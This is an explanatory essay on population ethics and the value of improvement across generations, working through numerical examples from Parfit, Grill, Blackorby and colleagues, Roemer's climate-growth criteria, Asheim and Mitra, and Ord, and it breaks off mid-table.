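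The value a theory assigns to a history can depend on when lives occur without depending on the order of the periods. Parfit once considered a limit on how much value good lives could add in any one period, with no limit on how much bad lives could subtract. Suppose the limit is 1,000 per century. If a single century contains good lives worth 10,000 and bad lives worth −2,000, its score is −1,000. If the same lives are spread evenly over ten centuries, each century scores 800, for a total of 8,000. Parfit called this sort of result absurd, because it makes one history very bad and another very good when both contain the same lives. Reversing the order of the ten centuries would not change the total.

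Valuing improvement doesn't avoid the repugnant conclusion either. If A and Z each last for a single generation, neither history has any drops, so the rule that subtracts half of every drop from the total gives the same verdict as the total view. The impossibility theorems apply just as directly, because in each of World A, Alpha and Y, everyone could live at the same time.

Spreading the lives over several generations doesn't help much to avoid the repugnant conclusion. If A's total of 1,000 billion rises from 200 to 300 to 500 billion over three generations, a bonus of half the overall rise brings it to 1,150 billion. Z still scores 2,000 billion if its welfare stays level throughout. Masny's account has the same limitation if a large enough gain in welfare can outweigh any failure to conserve a culture. He signed the 2021 statement, so this may not trouble him.

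The arguments for the total view count against order mattering more than its rival theories do. Someone who finds separability across people compelling will probably want to extend it to generations, so that past generations make no difference to how we compare options for future ones. The drop penalty violates that principle, so a defender of pattern-sensitive rules has to explain why the previous generation's welfare matters to the comparison when the happiness of the ancient Egyptians does not.

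Of the familiar devices, only discounting affects both problems. If later years count for less at a constant rate, a drab life has a finite value however long it lasts, as in the calculation for McTaggart's oyster. But discounting also ranks the falling history above the rising one. Kraut's suggestion avoids this if the value of a pleasure shrinks as the oyster has more of it, rather than as time passes.

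Someone who wants to rank A above Z and the rising history above the falling one can combine two rules, for instance by subtracting half of every drop in welfare from a critical-level score. With a critical level of 1, the rising history scores 12 and the falling history scores 9. The combined rule still leads to the sadistic conclusion because it uses a critical level, and it still faces the levelling-down objection because it penalizes drops. If generations differ in size, the rule must also specify whether a drop is measured in total or average welfare, because total welfare can rise from one generation to the next while average welfare falls.

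## A growing population whose average welfare falls

Suppose that the first three generations in a history contain 10, 20 and 40 people, and that each generation dies before the next begins. Everyone has a lifetime welfare of 10 in the first generation, 6 in the second and 3.5 in the third, and a life at 3.5 is still worth living. Total welfare rises from 100 to 120 to 140, while average welfare falls from 10 to 3.5.

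An observer could call this steady improvement or steady decline without getting any fact wrong. Critical-level scores, which subtract a fixed amount for each person, can go either way:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 100 | 120 | 140 |
| Average welfare | 10 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Total above a critical level of 1.5 | 85 | 90 | 80 |
| Total above a critical level of 3 | 70 | 60 | 20 |

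With a critical level below 1, the series rises throughout. Above 2 it falls throughout, and in between it rises and then falls.

Two people who think decline is bad in itself, and who agree completely about the value of improvement, can still rank this history and its reverse in opposite ways if one measures total welfare and the other measures average welfare. In the reverse, the 40 people at 3.5 live first and the 10 people at 10 live last. Both histories contain 360 units of welfare. If we subtract half of every drop in *total* welfare, the growing history still scores 360 and the reverse scores 340. If we subtract half of every drop in *average* welfare, the growing history scores 356.75 and the reverse still scores 360.

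"Living standards" usually means something like average welfare, and by that measure life in the growing history is getting worse, even though no individual's life need get worse. The third generation is worse off on average than its grandparents were, but it also contains thirty more people with lives worth living. Average welfare is a reasonable measure of how well people are doing at a given time, but a much less reasonable measure of how good a history is.

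### Ancient Egypt and the decision to have a child

The average view divides the 360 units in the growing history among all 70 people who ever live, for an average of about 5.14. The average was 10 after the first generation and 7.33 after the second, so on this view it would have been better if nobody had lived after the first ten people.

Now suppose a couple in the third generation could have a child whose lifetime welfare would be 5. The child would be better off than anyone else alive, but 5 is below 5.14, so the average view implies that having the child would make the history worse. Suppose archaeologists then discover that the first generation had a welfare of 8, not 10. The average over the whole history drops to 4.86, so the average view now implies that having the same child would make the history better, even though nothing about the child, the parents or their neighbors has changed.

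Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) traces it to a 1981 article by Jeff McMahan, though the example of the ancient Egyptians comes from Parfit. The objection has persuaded almost everyone that the average view, at least in its simple form, is false.

### Adding up the averages

The philosopher Kalle Grill tries to rescue what is attractive about averages. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, proposes taking the average lifetime welfare of the people born in each period and adding these averages together:

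V = a₁ + a₂ + a₃

The growing history scores 10 + 6 + 3.5 = 19.5. Adding the child with welfare 5 would raise the third generation's average from 3.5 to about 3.54, however well the first generation lived. Each generation with a positive average adds value, so the view no longer implies that history should have stopped early. Grill thinks this fits many people's attitude to the future. They don't much mind how many people are alive at any one time, as long as there are enough for rich and varied lives, but they want humanity to continue and to do well.

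Real lives overlap, so Grill has to decide which period each life belongs to. Counting a life in every year it lasts would reward early deaths. In his example, one person lives for 80 years with a lifetime welfare of 90. A second person has a lifetime welfare of 50 if they live to 80, or 48 if they die at 70. Their death at 70 lowers the average from 70 to 69 in each of the first seventy years but raises it from 70 to 90 in each of the last ten. The sum of the yearly averages is therefore 130 higher if they die early, even though their last ten years would have been good for them. Dating lives by their end or midpoint causes similar problems. Grill therefore assigns each life to its year of birth, which an early death can't change.

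Grill's view has its own version of the repugnant conclusion, which Thomas Hurka pointed out in 1982. Twenty generations at level 1 would score 20 and rank above the growing history. Similarly, 5 million years at level 1,000 would be no better than 5 billion years, roughly the sun's remaining lifetime, at level 1. Grill is willing to accept this. He thinks it is easier to accept than the original version for people who care more about how long humanity lasts than about how many people there are. He suggests that anyone who disagrees could give extra weight to high averages.

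Grill also says it seems better for every generation to do well than for some to do well and others badly, even if the lives are the same. His formula doesn't support this when generations are the same size. Suppose there are two generations of two people, and two of the four people have welfare 8 and the other two have welfare 2. The generations' averages add up to 10 whether each generation has one person of each kind or the two better-off people live in the same generation. Giving extra weight to high averages would move the formula further from Grill's judgment, because it would favor putting the better-off people together. The order of whole generations doesn't affect the total either, so the growing history and its reverse both score 19.5.

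Tarsney and his coauthors argue that Grill's view escapes only the literal version of the Egyptology objection. On this view, whether it would be good for a woman in ancient Mesoamerica to have a child could depend on how well off the Egyptians of her time were, even though she had no contact with them. If animals count too, a couple might do better not to have a baby in a year when periodical cicadas hatch, because the baby would then make less difference to the average.

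Special relativity raises a further problem, because observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two very distant events happened first. They could therefore disagree about which people belong to the same period, and so about which history is better. This is also a problem for theories that value improvement, if the histories they compare are spread across distant galaxies. It makes no practical difference to a history confined to the Earth.

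Tarsney and colleagues consider another objection decisive. Grill's view can imply that an outcome is better even though the same people exist and every one of them is worse off. In the growing history, suppose five embryos from the first generation are frozen and born in the third generation instead, and everyone's lifetime welfare falls by 0.2. The first generation's average falls to 9.8 and the second's to 5.8. The third generation now consists of 40 people at 3.3 and five at 9.8, so its average rises from 3.5 to about 4.02. The sum of the averages rises from 19.5 to about 19.62.

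In their own version, everyone loses a full unit, yet both groups' averages go up. This resembles Will Rogers's joke that when the "Okies" moved from Oklahoma to California, they raised the average intelligence of both states. The total and average views never have this result, because a loss to everyone in a fixed population lowers both the total and the average. But the problem can arise whenever we sort people into groups and add up the groups' averages, unless everyone is in one group or each person is in a group of their own.

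Grill recommends his view only for future people with good lives, but everyone in the example could be such a person, so the restriction doesn't help. Masny's account also implies that a history can be better even though everyone in it is worse off. But Masny can at least say that something else of value has survived, whereas in Grill's case only an average has improved.

### What the dead can contribute

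In *Intertemporally Consistent Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002) conclude that history must matter to some extent when we rank possible futures, although the Egyptology objection might suggest that it never should. They consider planners who look only at present and future welfare. Given some basic assumptions, these planners' rankings can agree with a single timeless ranking of histories only if that ranking implies the repugnant conclusion.

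A critical-level view shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose the critical level is 3. A man whose life has been worth 10 so far could live longer and gain another 2, which would make the world better by 2. A new child whose whole life would be worth 2 falls short of the critical level, so adding the child would make the world worse by 1. But a planner who ignores the past sees the same thing in both cases, one person with 2 units to come. Treating the cases alike matches the timeless ranking only if the critical level is zero, which brings back the repugnant conclusion. To avoid that conclusion, the planner has to know who has already been born.

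The past also matters if worse-off people have priority. A doctor with one dose of medicine and two patients would then want to know how well each patient's life had gone so far.

Neither case requires information about the welfare of people who are already dead. In *Intertemporal Social Evaluation* (2005), the same three economists propose an axiom called independence of the utilities of the dead. Suppose that some people's lives are already over, so their lifetime welfare, date of birth and length of life are the same whichever of two options we choose. The axiom requires that the ranking of the two options not depend on how well off those people were.

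This is a weak condition. It doesn't apply to living people whom the choice leaves unaffected, and it imposes no restriction if all generations overlap. But it becomes much stronger when combined with a version of the Pareto principle. Under this version, two outcomes are equally good if everyone has the same lifetime welfare in both, whenever they live, and one outcome is better than another if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off.

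Suppose a choice makes no difference to a woman who is alive today. By the first part of the principle, we can imagine that she was born centuries ago without changing the value of either option. She would then be dead when the choice arises, so the axiom implies that her welfare can't affect the ranking. The same argument applies to anyone the choice doesn't affect. If we also assume that people's identities don't matter and that small changes in welfare don't cause jumps in the ranking, the only rules left are those that add up each person's lifetime welfare, or some increasing function of it such as its square root.

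That theorem holds the population fixed. *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (1995), also by the three economists, uses a version of the axiom for populations of different sizes and arrives at the critical-level family of views, which includes the total view. It also rules out discounting.

A theory that values improvement on the past violates the axiom, because it can make the choice of how many people to create depend on the welfare of people who are dead. Suppose that the first two generations of the growing history are dead, and that the third could consist of 40 people at 3.5, for a total of 140, or 20 people at 6.5, for a total of 130. Suppose also that a rule adds up welfare but subtracts 5 points for every unit by which average welfare falls from one generation to the next. The second generation averaged 6, so the larger population would bring a drop of 2.5 and a penalty of 12.5. It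 would contribute only 127.5, and the smaller population would be better. If the second generation had averaged 3, neither option would bring a drop, and the larger population would be better.

This looks like the Egyptology objection again, but a defender has a reasonable reply. Tarsney and colleagues allow that some facts about unaffected people can be relevant. For example, someone might think it bad to create a person who would be much worse off than others in the same community. That view may be wrong, but it is not absurd in the way that consulting the ancient Egyptians is. Perhaps parents and children are related closely enough that the parents' welfare is relevant too. This is plausible when generations overlap and pass things on to each other, but less plausible for people who never meet.

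Dropping the Pareto principle but keeping the axiom about the dead is of limited help. Blackorby and colleagues examine weaker versions of the principle that allow dates of birth to matter. They assume that a change in someone's date of birth can always be offset by changing that person's welfare by an amount that doesn't depend on anyone else. Under that assumption, the axiom still leads to a sum, though each life's contribution may depend on when the person was born. This permits position-weighted rules but still excludes pattern-sensitive ones.

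The economists also reject position weights. If the same life counts for more at one date than another, we could move it to the favored date, make it slightly worse, and still count the change as an improvement, even though one person would be worse off and nobody would be better off.

A rule could value improvement without violating the axiom by penalizing decline only between people whose lives overlap. It would give up the assumption about offsetting changes, because the amount needed to offset a change would depend on who else was alive. But the penalty would never apply to the three generations here, since they don't overlap. The axiom is less of a problem for Masny's account, because it concerns what the dead left behind and not how well off they were.

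### When a better world isn't moral progress

Even if everyone agreed on how to measure welfare in each period, the figures might not show whether there had been *moral* progress. The philosopher Dale Jamieson describes a "naïve conception" on which moral progress occurs when a later state of affairs is better than an earlier one, or when right acts become more common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, this conception works well if there is a single fixed standard of right action, but few philosophers now think one standard is enough.

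The total view gives a single standard for comparing outcomes. Someone who combined it with the first half of the naïve conception would call the growing history moral progress because total welfare rises from 100 to 120 to 140. But the population might have grown because a parasite that killed many children died out, without anyone becoming kinder or wiser, or even trying to help.

Buchanan and Powell's *The Evolution of Moral Progress* uses a similar example to distinguish improvement from a moral point of view from moral progress strictly speaking. If a natural change in the environment wiped out many infectious diseases, the world would be better by almost any moral standard. They think calling this moral progress would still be strange, because it wouldn't involve anybody's moral capacities, such as the ability to follow a moral argument or to act from concern for others.

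Human actions with selfish motives are harder to classify. In 212 the Roman emperor Caracalla extended citizenship to free men throughout the empire, perhaps only to raise taxes, recruit soldiers and calm unrest. Homicide rates in Europe have fallen about fiftyfold since the fifteenth century. Some historians and psychologists credit the rise of strong states and markets, which gave people selfish reasons to be peaceful. Buchanan and Powell accept such changes as moral progress in a weaker sense, but reserve "moral progress in the robust sense" for changes that involve exercising or improving moral capacities.

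A total could include many of the effects of moral progress in the robust sense. When abolitionists persuaded people to end slavery, the people they helped to free had better lives, and a complete sum would include the difference. The sum could even include moral improvement itself, if being a better person is part of having a good life. But the same increase could have come from better harvests, and we couldn't tell from the total which had happened.

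Some moral progress might barely change total welfare. Buchanan and Powell think that many people once refrained from killing only because they feared punishment, and that people who believe killing is wrong have since replaced them. This change is moral progress, though the threat of punishment alone might have kept the number of murders nearly as low. Other moral progress might lower total welfare for a time. The concept of sexual harassment gave victims a way to explain what was wrong with how people treated them and has helped them fight such treatment, but some may at first have felt worse about things they had previously tried to ignore.

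Moral progress can also change whose welfare people count. Suppose the historian who recorded the first generation of the growing history left out 30 slaves, each with a welfare of 1. With the slaves included, the first generation has a total of 130 and an average of 3.25. Total welfare then falls from the first generation to the second, and average welfare rises, the opposite of what the original figures showed. Including everyone from the beginning would avoid this mistake. But the sum can't show that people had to learn to count the slaves, or that learning this was an important moral change.

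A utilitarian can accept all of this. Peter Singer, for example, thinks that people make moral progress when they use reason to overcome bias and give equal consideration to everyone's interests. He also thinks morality aims at maximizing overall well-being, but how impartial people are is a separate question from how much well-being there is. A generation could become far more impartial during a long drought even as its total welfare fell.

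Buchanan and Powell also doubt that we can always say whether there has been moral progress overall. They list several types of progress, including better moral reasoning, better motivation and better compliance with sound moral norms. A society can improve in one way while getting worse in another, and there may be no common scale for comparing them. People in Western societies, for instance, take the interests of animals more seriously than they did a few decades ago, but most of them still eat factory-farmed meat. Their understanding has improved more than their motivation. A total that included animals could measure how much welfare the animals had gained or lost, but not this gap between people's understanding and their motivation.

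## Climate policy that requires each generation to be better off

Economists who compare climate policies usually add up the welfare of all future generations and give later generations less weight. Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre (2010), in *A Dynamic Analysis of Human Welfare in a Warming Planet*, instead make improvement part of the goal. They look for the policy that makes the first generation as well off as possible while guaranteeing that welfare keeps growing at a fixed rate. Because they fit their model to economic data, they can estimate how much welfare the first generation would give up to meet that guarantee.

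The model contains an endless series of generations, each lasting 25 years. A single person represents each generation, so the model leaves out inequality among people alive at the same time. That person's welfare is a product of four things:

W = (consumption)^0.32 × (educated leisure)^0.65 × (knowledge)^0.02 × (biosphere)^0.01

Educated leisure is free time multiplied by a person's level of education, on the theory that educated people can do more with their time. Knowledge is society's stock of science and culture. The last term measures how far atmospheric carbon dioxide is below a level the economists treat as catastrophic.

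The exponents imply that a 10 percent rise in consumption raises welfare by about 3 percent, while the same rise in knowledge raises it by only 0.2 percent. Between 2000 and the point where carbon dioxide stabilizes, the gap between its actual and catastrophic levels shrinks by nearly a third, which directly lowers welfare by less than half a percent. Climate policy affects people in the model mainly by limiting what they can produce.

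Each generation passes on to the next its capital and knowledge, after some of each has worn out, and an atmosphere containing its emissions. Its teachers also educate the children who will be the next generation's workers. Goods production uses skilled labor, capital, knowledge and emissions, so a society with more knowledge can produce the same amount while emitting less.

Llavador and his coauthors adopt an emissions path based on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, because they think the science linking emissions to carbon dioxide concentrations is too unsettled to work out the best path. World emissions average 6.97 billion tonnes of carbon a year for the first generation, 4.43 billion for the second and 0.4 billion after that, which holds carbon dioxide at 450 parts per million from 2075. The data on production and welfare come from the United States, so the results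 describe a typical American. In one scenario the United States keeps its 24 percent share of world emissions, and in the other it gets only a share proportional to its population.

### Why they reject discounted sums

Roemer's working paper *The Ethics of Distribution in a Warming Planet* (2009) examines the usual reasons for giving later generations less weight. One treats humanity as a single, impatient consumer who lives forever. The economist William Nordhaus uses market interest rates and growth rates to estimate this impatience at 1.5 percent a year. At that rate, the welfare of people living a century from now counts for less than a quarter as much as ours. Roemer replies that someone may be impatient about their own future, but our great-grandchildren are different people, and they can't be impatient to consume something now.

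Another argument for maximizing a discounted sum of welfare starts from parents' concern for their children. Suppose each parent's overall welfare is their own standard of living plus a fraction of their child's overall welfare. The child's overall welfare includes the same fraction of the grandchild's, and so on, which makes the first parent's overall welfare a discounted sum over all generations. Roemer accepts the algebra but points out that maximizing this sum means maximizing the welfare of the first generation. Later generations would get little weight if parents didn't care much about their children.

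The most convincing reason to discount later generations' welfare, in Roemer's view, is that those generations might never exist. In his 2007 review of climate economics for the British government, Nicholas Stern put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent a year, which gives welfare a century away about 90 percent of the weight of present welfare. Roemer thinks this is a good argument for someone who already wants to maximize the sum of welfare across generations.

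The choice of discount rate can change which policy is favored. Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite utility*, gives numbers for Parfit's case of a society that either conserves or depletes a resource. Conservation gives every generation a welfare of 2 forever, while depletion gives the first two generations 3 and everyone after them 1. With 25-year generations, Nordhaus's rate multiplies welfare by about 0.69 for each generation of delay, which is just low enough to favor depletion. Stern's rate multiplies it by about 0.975, which favors conservation by a wide margin.

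Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre make a more basic objection in a companion paper, *Sustainability in the Presence of Global Warming*. They hold that the date of a person's birth is morally arbitrary, and conclude that every generation has a right to be at least as well off as any other. Sidgwick, by contrast, used nearly the same premise to support giving everyone's happiness equal weight in a sum.

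### What growth would cost

That right leads to their first criterion, which is to find the highest level of welfare that every generation can reach. Economists call this maximin, because it maximizes the minimum. The second criterion adds a required growth rate g per generation:

Make Λ as large as possible, subject to Wₜ ≥ (1 + g)^(t−1) × Λ for every generation t

If g is zero, this is the first criterion again. If g is positive, Λ is the first generation's welfare and every later generation must do better by at least the required amount. Llavador and colleagues solved the problem for three growth rates, with welfare in 2000 set at 1:

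| Growth per year | Growth per generation | First generation, 24% emissions share | First generation, per-person share | Fourth generation, 24% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.258 | 1.169 | 1.26 |
| 1% | 28% | 1.248 | 1.159 | 2.63 |
| 2% | 64% | 1.234 | 1.146 | 5.45 |

Compared with no growth, growth of 1 percent a year lowers the first generation's welfare by about 0.85 percent, and 2 percent lowers it by about 1.9 percent. In return, the fourth generation has more than four times the welfare it would otherwise have. The economists offer no rule for choosing the growth rate g, but they find 2 percent more attractive than zero.

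These figures are the best results the model allows, not forecasts. The first generation gives up little, largely because of how the model treats education. A unit of teaching produces about 35 units of skilled time in the next generation, however skilled people already are, so a society can keep growing by putting a little more effort into teaching. At 2 percent growth, the share of people's time spent on education rises from 3.3 to about 4.7 percent, and the share spent on research more than doubles. If education had diminishing returns, the first generation would have to give up more. Even without growth, the results are sensitive to how much skilled time teaching produces. When the economists lowered the figure from 35 to 31, the level of welfare that could be sustained forever fell from 26 percent to about 10 percent above the 2000 level.

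Much also depends on the welfare index. In the scenario with per-person emissions and no growth, consumption eventually falls to 85 percent of its 2000 level, yet welfare is 17 percent higher than in 2000. Nearly all of the gain comes from educated leisure, which is hours of leisure multiplied by education. Without that multiplication, welfare would end up about 4 percent below its 2000 level. The claim that this path makes people better off therefore relies on the assumption that schooling makes leisure a third more valuable.

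The growth criterion can also rank the rising and falling histories. Llavador and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to dividing each generation's welfare by the growth it should have had and then looking at the smallest result. If growth should be 64 percent per period, we divide welfare in the second period by 1.64 and welfare in the third by 2.69. The level history 5, 5, 5 makes a useful comparison:

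| History | Worst-off generation | Smallest result after dividing |
|---|---|---|
| Rising: 2, 5, 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Level: 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 1.86 |
| Falling: 8, 5, 2 | 2 | 0.74 |

Maximin ranks the level history first and the other two equally. The growth criterion ranks the rising history first, the level one second and the falling one last. It doesn't add up welfare, so it is neither a position-weighted sum nor a bonus for improvement. But it judges generations differently depending on when they live, since a generation at 5 in the third period counts as having done worse than a generation at 2 in the first. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a person's date of birth is morally arbitrary.

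### Who pays for the growth

All three histories in the table total 15. Moving from the level history to the rising one takes 3 units from the first generation and gives them to the third, which was equally well off, leaving the first generation worst off and the third best off. Llavador and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how to justify a sacrifice by the worst-off generation for the sake of generations that will be better off anyway.

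Their answer is that the first generation has a right to be as well off as its descendants but may choose to give it up. In passages that Asheim (2016) quotes in *Sustainable growth*, Roemer suggests that people want their children to be better off than they are and will make sacrifices for this. To include people without children, he adds that each generation wants human development to continue. He insists that a generation may give up its own claim but may not discount the claims of others.

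This is why Roemer can appeal to what parents want even though he refuses to let their altruism decide how much the future counts. Under the discounted sum, a generation that cares little about its children can take from them, but under his proposal it can only decline to give them more than their due.

Llavador and colleagues also mention pride in achievements such as space travel and longer lives. They note that someone in a poor country may be unwilling to make sacrifices for people in a richer one, but willing to make them for unborn strangers who will be richer than they are. Many people do seem to have this attitude, but that doesn't show it is right, and it may partly reflect the hope that their own descendants will be among those strangers.

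A more practical difficulty is that each generation contains many people, some of whom would gladly give up some welfare for growth while others would not or could not. The model can't represent this disagreement because it has only one person in each generation. With a slightly different calibration, Llavador and colleagues find that 2 percent growth would leave the first generation 22 percent above the 2000 level instead of 24 percent. They warn that the loss would fall hardest on the very poor, which might make the trade not worth it.

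Roemer's justification also shows less about the value of progress than it might seem to. If parents care about their children's lives, a policy that improves those lives gives the parents something they want. The economists deliberately leave this concern out of their welfare index so that it measures each generation's own quality of life. If it were included, growth might be good for the first generation too. In 1978, the economist Guillermo Calvo proposed a similar criterion, which measures each generation's welfare as a mixture of its own standard of living and its descendants', then maximizes the welfare of whichever generation is worst off. As Asheim observes, this combines maximin with growth. It doesn't assume that a rising history is better than a falling one for any reason beyond what people want for their descendants.

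Asheim also finds that a fixed growth rate is too rigid for some standard economic models. In one, each additional unit of capital adds less to production, and the amount it adds eventually approaches zero. In another, production depends on a natural resource that will run out. In both models, welfare can't grow at a constant percentage rate forever, however low the positive level it starts from. The criterion therefore gives no recommendation, even when everyone could be kept fairly well off.

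### Ignoring a better-off present

Asheim and Mitra (2008) develop a more flexible rule, sustainable discounted utilitarianism, in *Sustainability and discounted utilitarianism in models of economic growth*. It works like a discounted average of welfare over all generations, except that it gives no weight to the present generation's welfare whenever that generation is better off than the future.

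To apply it, we start far in the future and work backward. Suppose V is the value of everything that happens after a given generation, and that generation's own welfare is w. With a discount factor of d, the value including that generation is

(1 − d) × w + d × V if w is no greater than V

V if w is greater than V

In the depletion case, the generations at 1 have a value of 1. The two earlier generations at 3 are better off than that, so the rule gives no weight to them and the whole history is worth 1. Conservation is worth 2, so the rule ranks it above depletion for every discount factor, including the one at which the ordinary discounted sum ranks depletion higher.

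It rests on an equity condition that both egalitarians and utilitarians can accept. Suppose the present generation makes a sacrifice that gives all future generations the same gain, and is still better off than they are. Under the condition, the sacrifice can't have made things worse. Asheim and Mitra combine this with discounting, so the present generation has no unlimited duty to save for richer descendants.

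The rule was designed for endless histories, so the rising and falling histories need continuations. The simplest choice is to continue each at its final level. With d at 0.9, the rising history 2, 5, 8, 8, 8… is worth 7.13 and the falling history 8, 5, 2, 2, 2… is worth 2. The ordinary discounted average also ranks the rising history higher, by 7.13 to 2.87, so the ranking alone does not show a preference for improvement. The histories no longer differ only in order, because one now has endlessly many generations at 8 and the other has endlessly many at 2.

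A fairer test gives both histories the same continuation. If every later generation is at 5, they tie at 4.7. In the rising history, the rule ignores the generation at 8 because the people after it are worse off. In the falling history, it ignores both the 8 and the 5. In both cases, only the generation at 2 lowers the value below 5. If every later generation is at 8 instead, the falling history comes out slightly ahead, at 7.16 to 7.13, because discounting then matters more.

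Sustainable discounted utilitarianism is therefore trajectory-sensitive, but it doesn't reward improvement. It protects later people from being worse off than earlier people. Once that condition is met, it gives earlier people more weight, as discounting does.

Ignoring some people's welfare is a drawback of the rule. In the falling history that continues at 2, the value stays the same whether the first generation is raised from 8 to 80 or lowered from 8 to 3. Making the first generation worse off is therefore not bad under the rule, though most people would think it is. This problem differs slightly from Masny's levelling-down objection, since the change isn't good under the rule either.

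Asheim and Mitra can reply that such cases rarely arise when a society chooses the best policy available. If the present generation could be much better off than future ones, it could usually invest some of what it has, and the rule would favor doing so. In the model where capital becomes less productive as it accumulates, a poor society following the rule grows, and a rich one stays level. In the model with a dwindling resource, ordinary discounting drives consumption toward zero at any positive discount rate, even though constant consumption is possible. Under the sustainable version, welfare never falls. It rises for a while and then levels off if capital is productive enough at the start.

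Asheim argues that this rule fits Roemer's motivation better than a fixed growth rate, since each generation must help descendants who would otherwise be worse off and may choose to make them better off still. The recommended amount of growth depends on what the economy can support. Someone who thinks improvement is valuable in itself will find the rule unsatisfying, because under it a rich society that could keep growing may have no reason to.

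### Histories that never end

Order also matters in endless histories for a reason unrelated to progress. If infinitely many generations each have a welfare of 2, the total is infinite, and it is still infinite if they each have 8. The total view therefore doesn't rank the second history higher, although it is obviously better.

Discounting usually makes the sum finite, and Roemer suspects this is why many economists use it. He compares them to someone who looks for a lost ring under the street lamp because that is the only place with enough light. In the climate model, though, ordinary discount factors don't make the sum finite. Education could make each generation up to about 35 times as skilled as the last, so welfare could grow much faster than these factors would shrink it. The discounted sum has an upper limit only if the factor is below about 0.03 per generation, far lower than Nordhaus's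 0.69 or Stern's 0.975.

A different approach compares running totals of welfare. On the overtaking criterion, which the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker introduced in the 1960s, one history is better than another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays there. In the depletion case, the running totals are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 under conservation, and 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9 under depletion. Conservation is ahead from the fifth generation on, so it is better on this criterion, which doesn't discount anyone's welfare.

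The rising and falling histories tie on this approach if they have the same continuation, because both running totals reach 15 after three periods and are equal from then on. The same is true whenever two histories differ only in the order of finitely many generations. But suppose each history repeats forever:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total of 2, 5, 8, 2, 5, 8… | 2 | 7 | 15 | 17 | 22 | 30 |
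| Running total of 8, 5, 2, 8, 5, 2… | 8 | 13 | 15 | 23 | 28 | 30 |

The second history is 6 units ahead two-thirds of the time and never behind. It is therefore better under catching up, a slightly weaker version of overtaking that requires only that a history's total not keep falling short by some fixed amount. Rearranging each block of three turns one history into the other, so the ranking depends entirely on order. Nobody adopted the criterion to express a view about decline, and it favors the history made of repeated declines only because the good periods in each block come sooner.

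Jonsson discusses a similar pair of histories that has received more attention. In one, welfare repeats the pattern 2, 2, 1 forever, and in the other it repeats 1, 1, 2. Overtaking ranks the first higher, and many people agree. But both contain infinitely many people at 2 and infinitely many at 1, so the same people could exist in both, each as well off in one as in the other, and only live at different times.

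People have no natural order as dates do. The philosopher Amanda Askell holds that people are what ultimately matter and concludes that such histories can't be ranked. Jonsson tries to keep the ranking by comparing people in order of birth. We compare the first person born in one history with the first born in the other, then the second with the second, whoever they are. Most people already think about climate policy this way, since the policy we choose will affect which individuals are born.

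Comparing histories person by person can conflict with comparing them date by date, even when welfare at every date is the same. Jonsson borrows a case from Askell in which a freezer contains infinitely many embryos, and an island has room for one person at a time. Living conditions alternate forever, giving a welfare of 1 in odd periods and 2 in even periods. Suppose we move the first person to the second period, the second person to the fourth, the fourth to the sixth, and so on. Everyone in a later odd period moves two periods earlier, which fills the gap at the beginning. The first person's welfare rises from 1 to 2, and nobody else's changes. Anyone who compares individuals must say that the new arrangement is better, although welfare at every date is unchanged. Jonsson takes this as a reason not to insist on comparing individuals in endless histories.

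### Equal treatment and a single number

A cleverer formula that gives each endless history a number, with higher numbers for better histories, would not avoid these difficulties. The economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no such formula can satisfy both the Pareto principle and anonymity, the condition that swapping two generations makes no difference.

The theorem holds even if welfare can only be 0 or 1. Assign each generation a different fraction between 0 and 1, so that every fraction is used. Choose any cut-off between 0 and 1, and give welfare 1 to each generation whose fraction is below the cut-off and 0 to every other generation. Then raise one generation from 0 to 1. By the Pareto principle, the improved history must have a higher number than the original, so there is a gap on the number line between their two numbers.

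If we choose a higher cut-off, infinitely many generations go from 0 to 1. Because swaps make no difference, we can move the one extra 1 in the improved history to one of those generations. The history with the higher cut-off then has all the same 1s and more, so it must get a higher number than the improved history. The gaps for different cut-offs therefore never overlap. But every gap contains a fraction, and we can list all the fractions one after another but not all the cut-offs, so there are too many cut-offs for each to have its own gap.

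The theorem allows some rankings that treat generations equally. Overtaking meets both requirements, but it leaves some pairs of histories unranked. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) proved in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* that its verdicts can't be turned into numbers either. Roemer doesn't think leaving some questions unanswered is a defect in an ethical theory, but this is little help to a government if one of those questions is which climate policy to adopt.

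Sustainable discounted utilitarianism does provide a number, but it satisfies neither requirement fully. It violates the Pareto principle when it gives no weight to a gain for a generation that is already better off than the future. It also treats generations unequally. If every later generation is at 8, swapping the first and third generations of the rising history raises its value from 7.13 to 7.16.

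## Bringing progress forward by a year

Someone who ranks histories by their total value can still want humanity to progress, and to do so sooner. If life keeps getting better, reaching every stage a year early makes most later dates better than they would have been. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord works out the value of such a head start.

Ord draws the future as a curve. Its height v(t) is the value of humanity at time t, in units per year, and it runs from the present, t = 0, to humanity's end at time T. The value of the future is the area under the curve:

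V = ∫₀ᵀ v(t) dt = v̄ × T

where v̄ is the average height. The height can include more than welfare, such as art, knowledge or a penalty for inequality among people alive at the same time. It could even be average welfare at each moment, which would give something close to Grill's sum of averages. But value has to be additively separable across time, so the model excludes the view that ranks histories by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Ord doesn't discount, and avoids infinite totals by assuming that the future ends eventually, however long it lasts.

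In a smooth version of the rising history, the future lasts 300 years and its value climbs steadily from 2 to 8 units a year. The average is 5 units a year, and the total is 1,500.

### Four ways to change the curve

Ord distinguishes four simple changes. An advancement shifts the curve left, so humanity reaches every level a fixed number of years sooner. A speed-up compresses the curve horizontally, so the number of years gained keeps growing. With a 1 percent speed-up, people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101. At every date, a gain raises the curve by the same amount, and an enhancement multiplies its height by the same factor.

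In the table, δ is a number of years, b is an amount of value per year, and γ is a factor slightly above 1. The first three formulas are approximations that work for small changes.

| Change | New curve | Effect on total value | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement, fixed end date | v(t + δ) | (v(T) − v(0)) × δ | 1 year: +6 |
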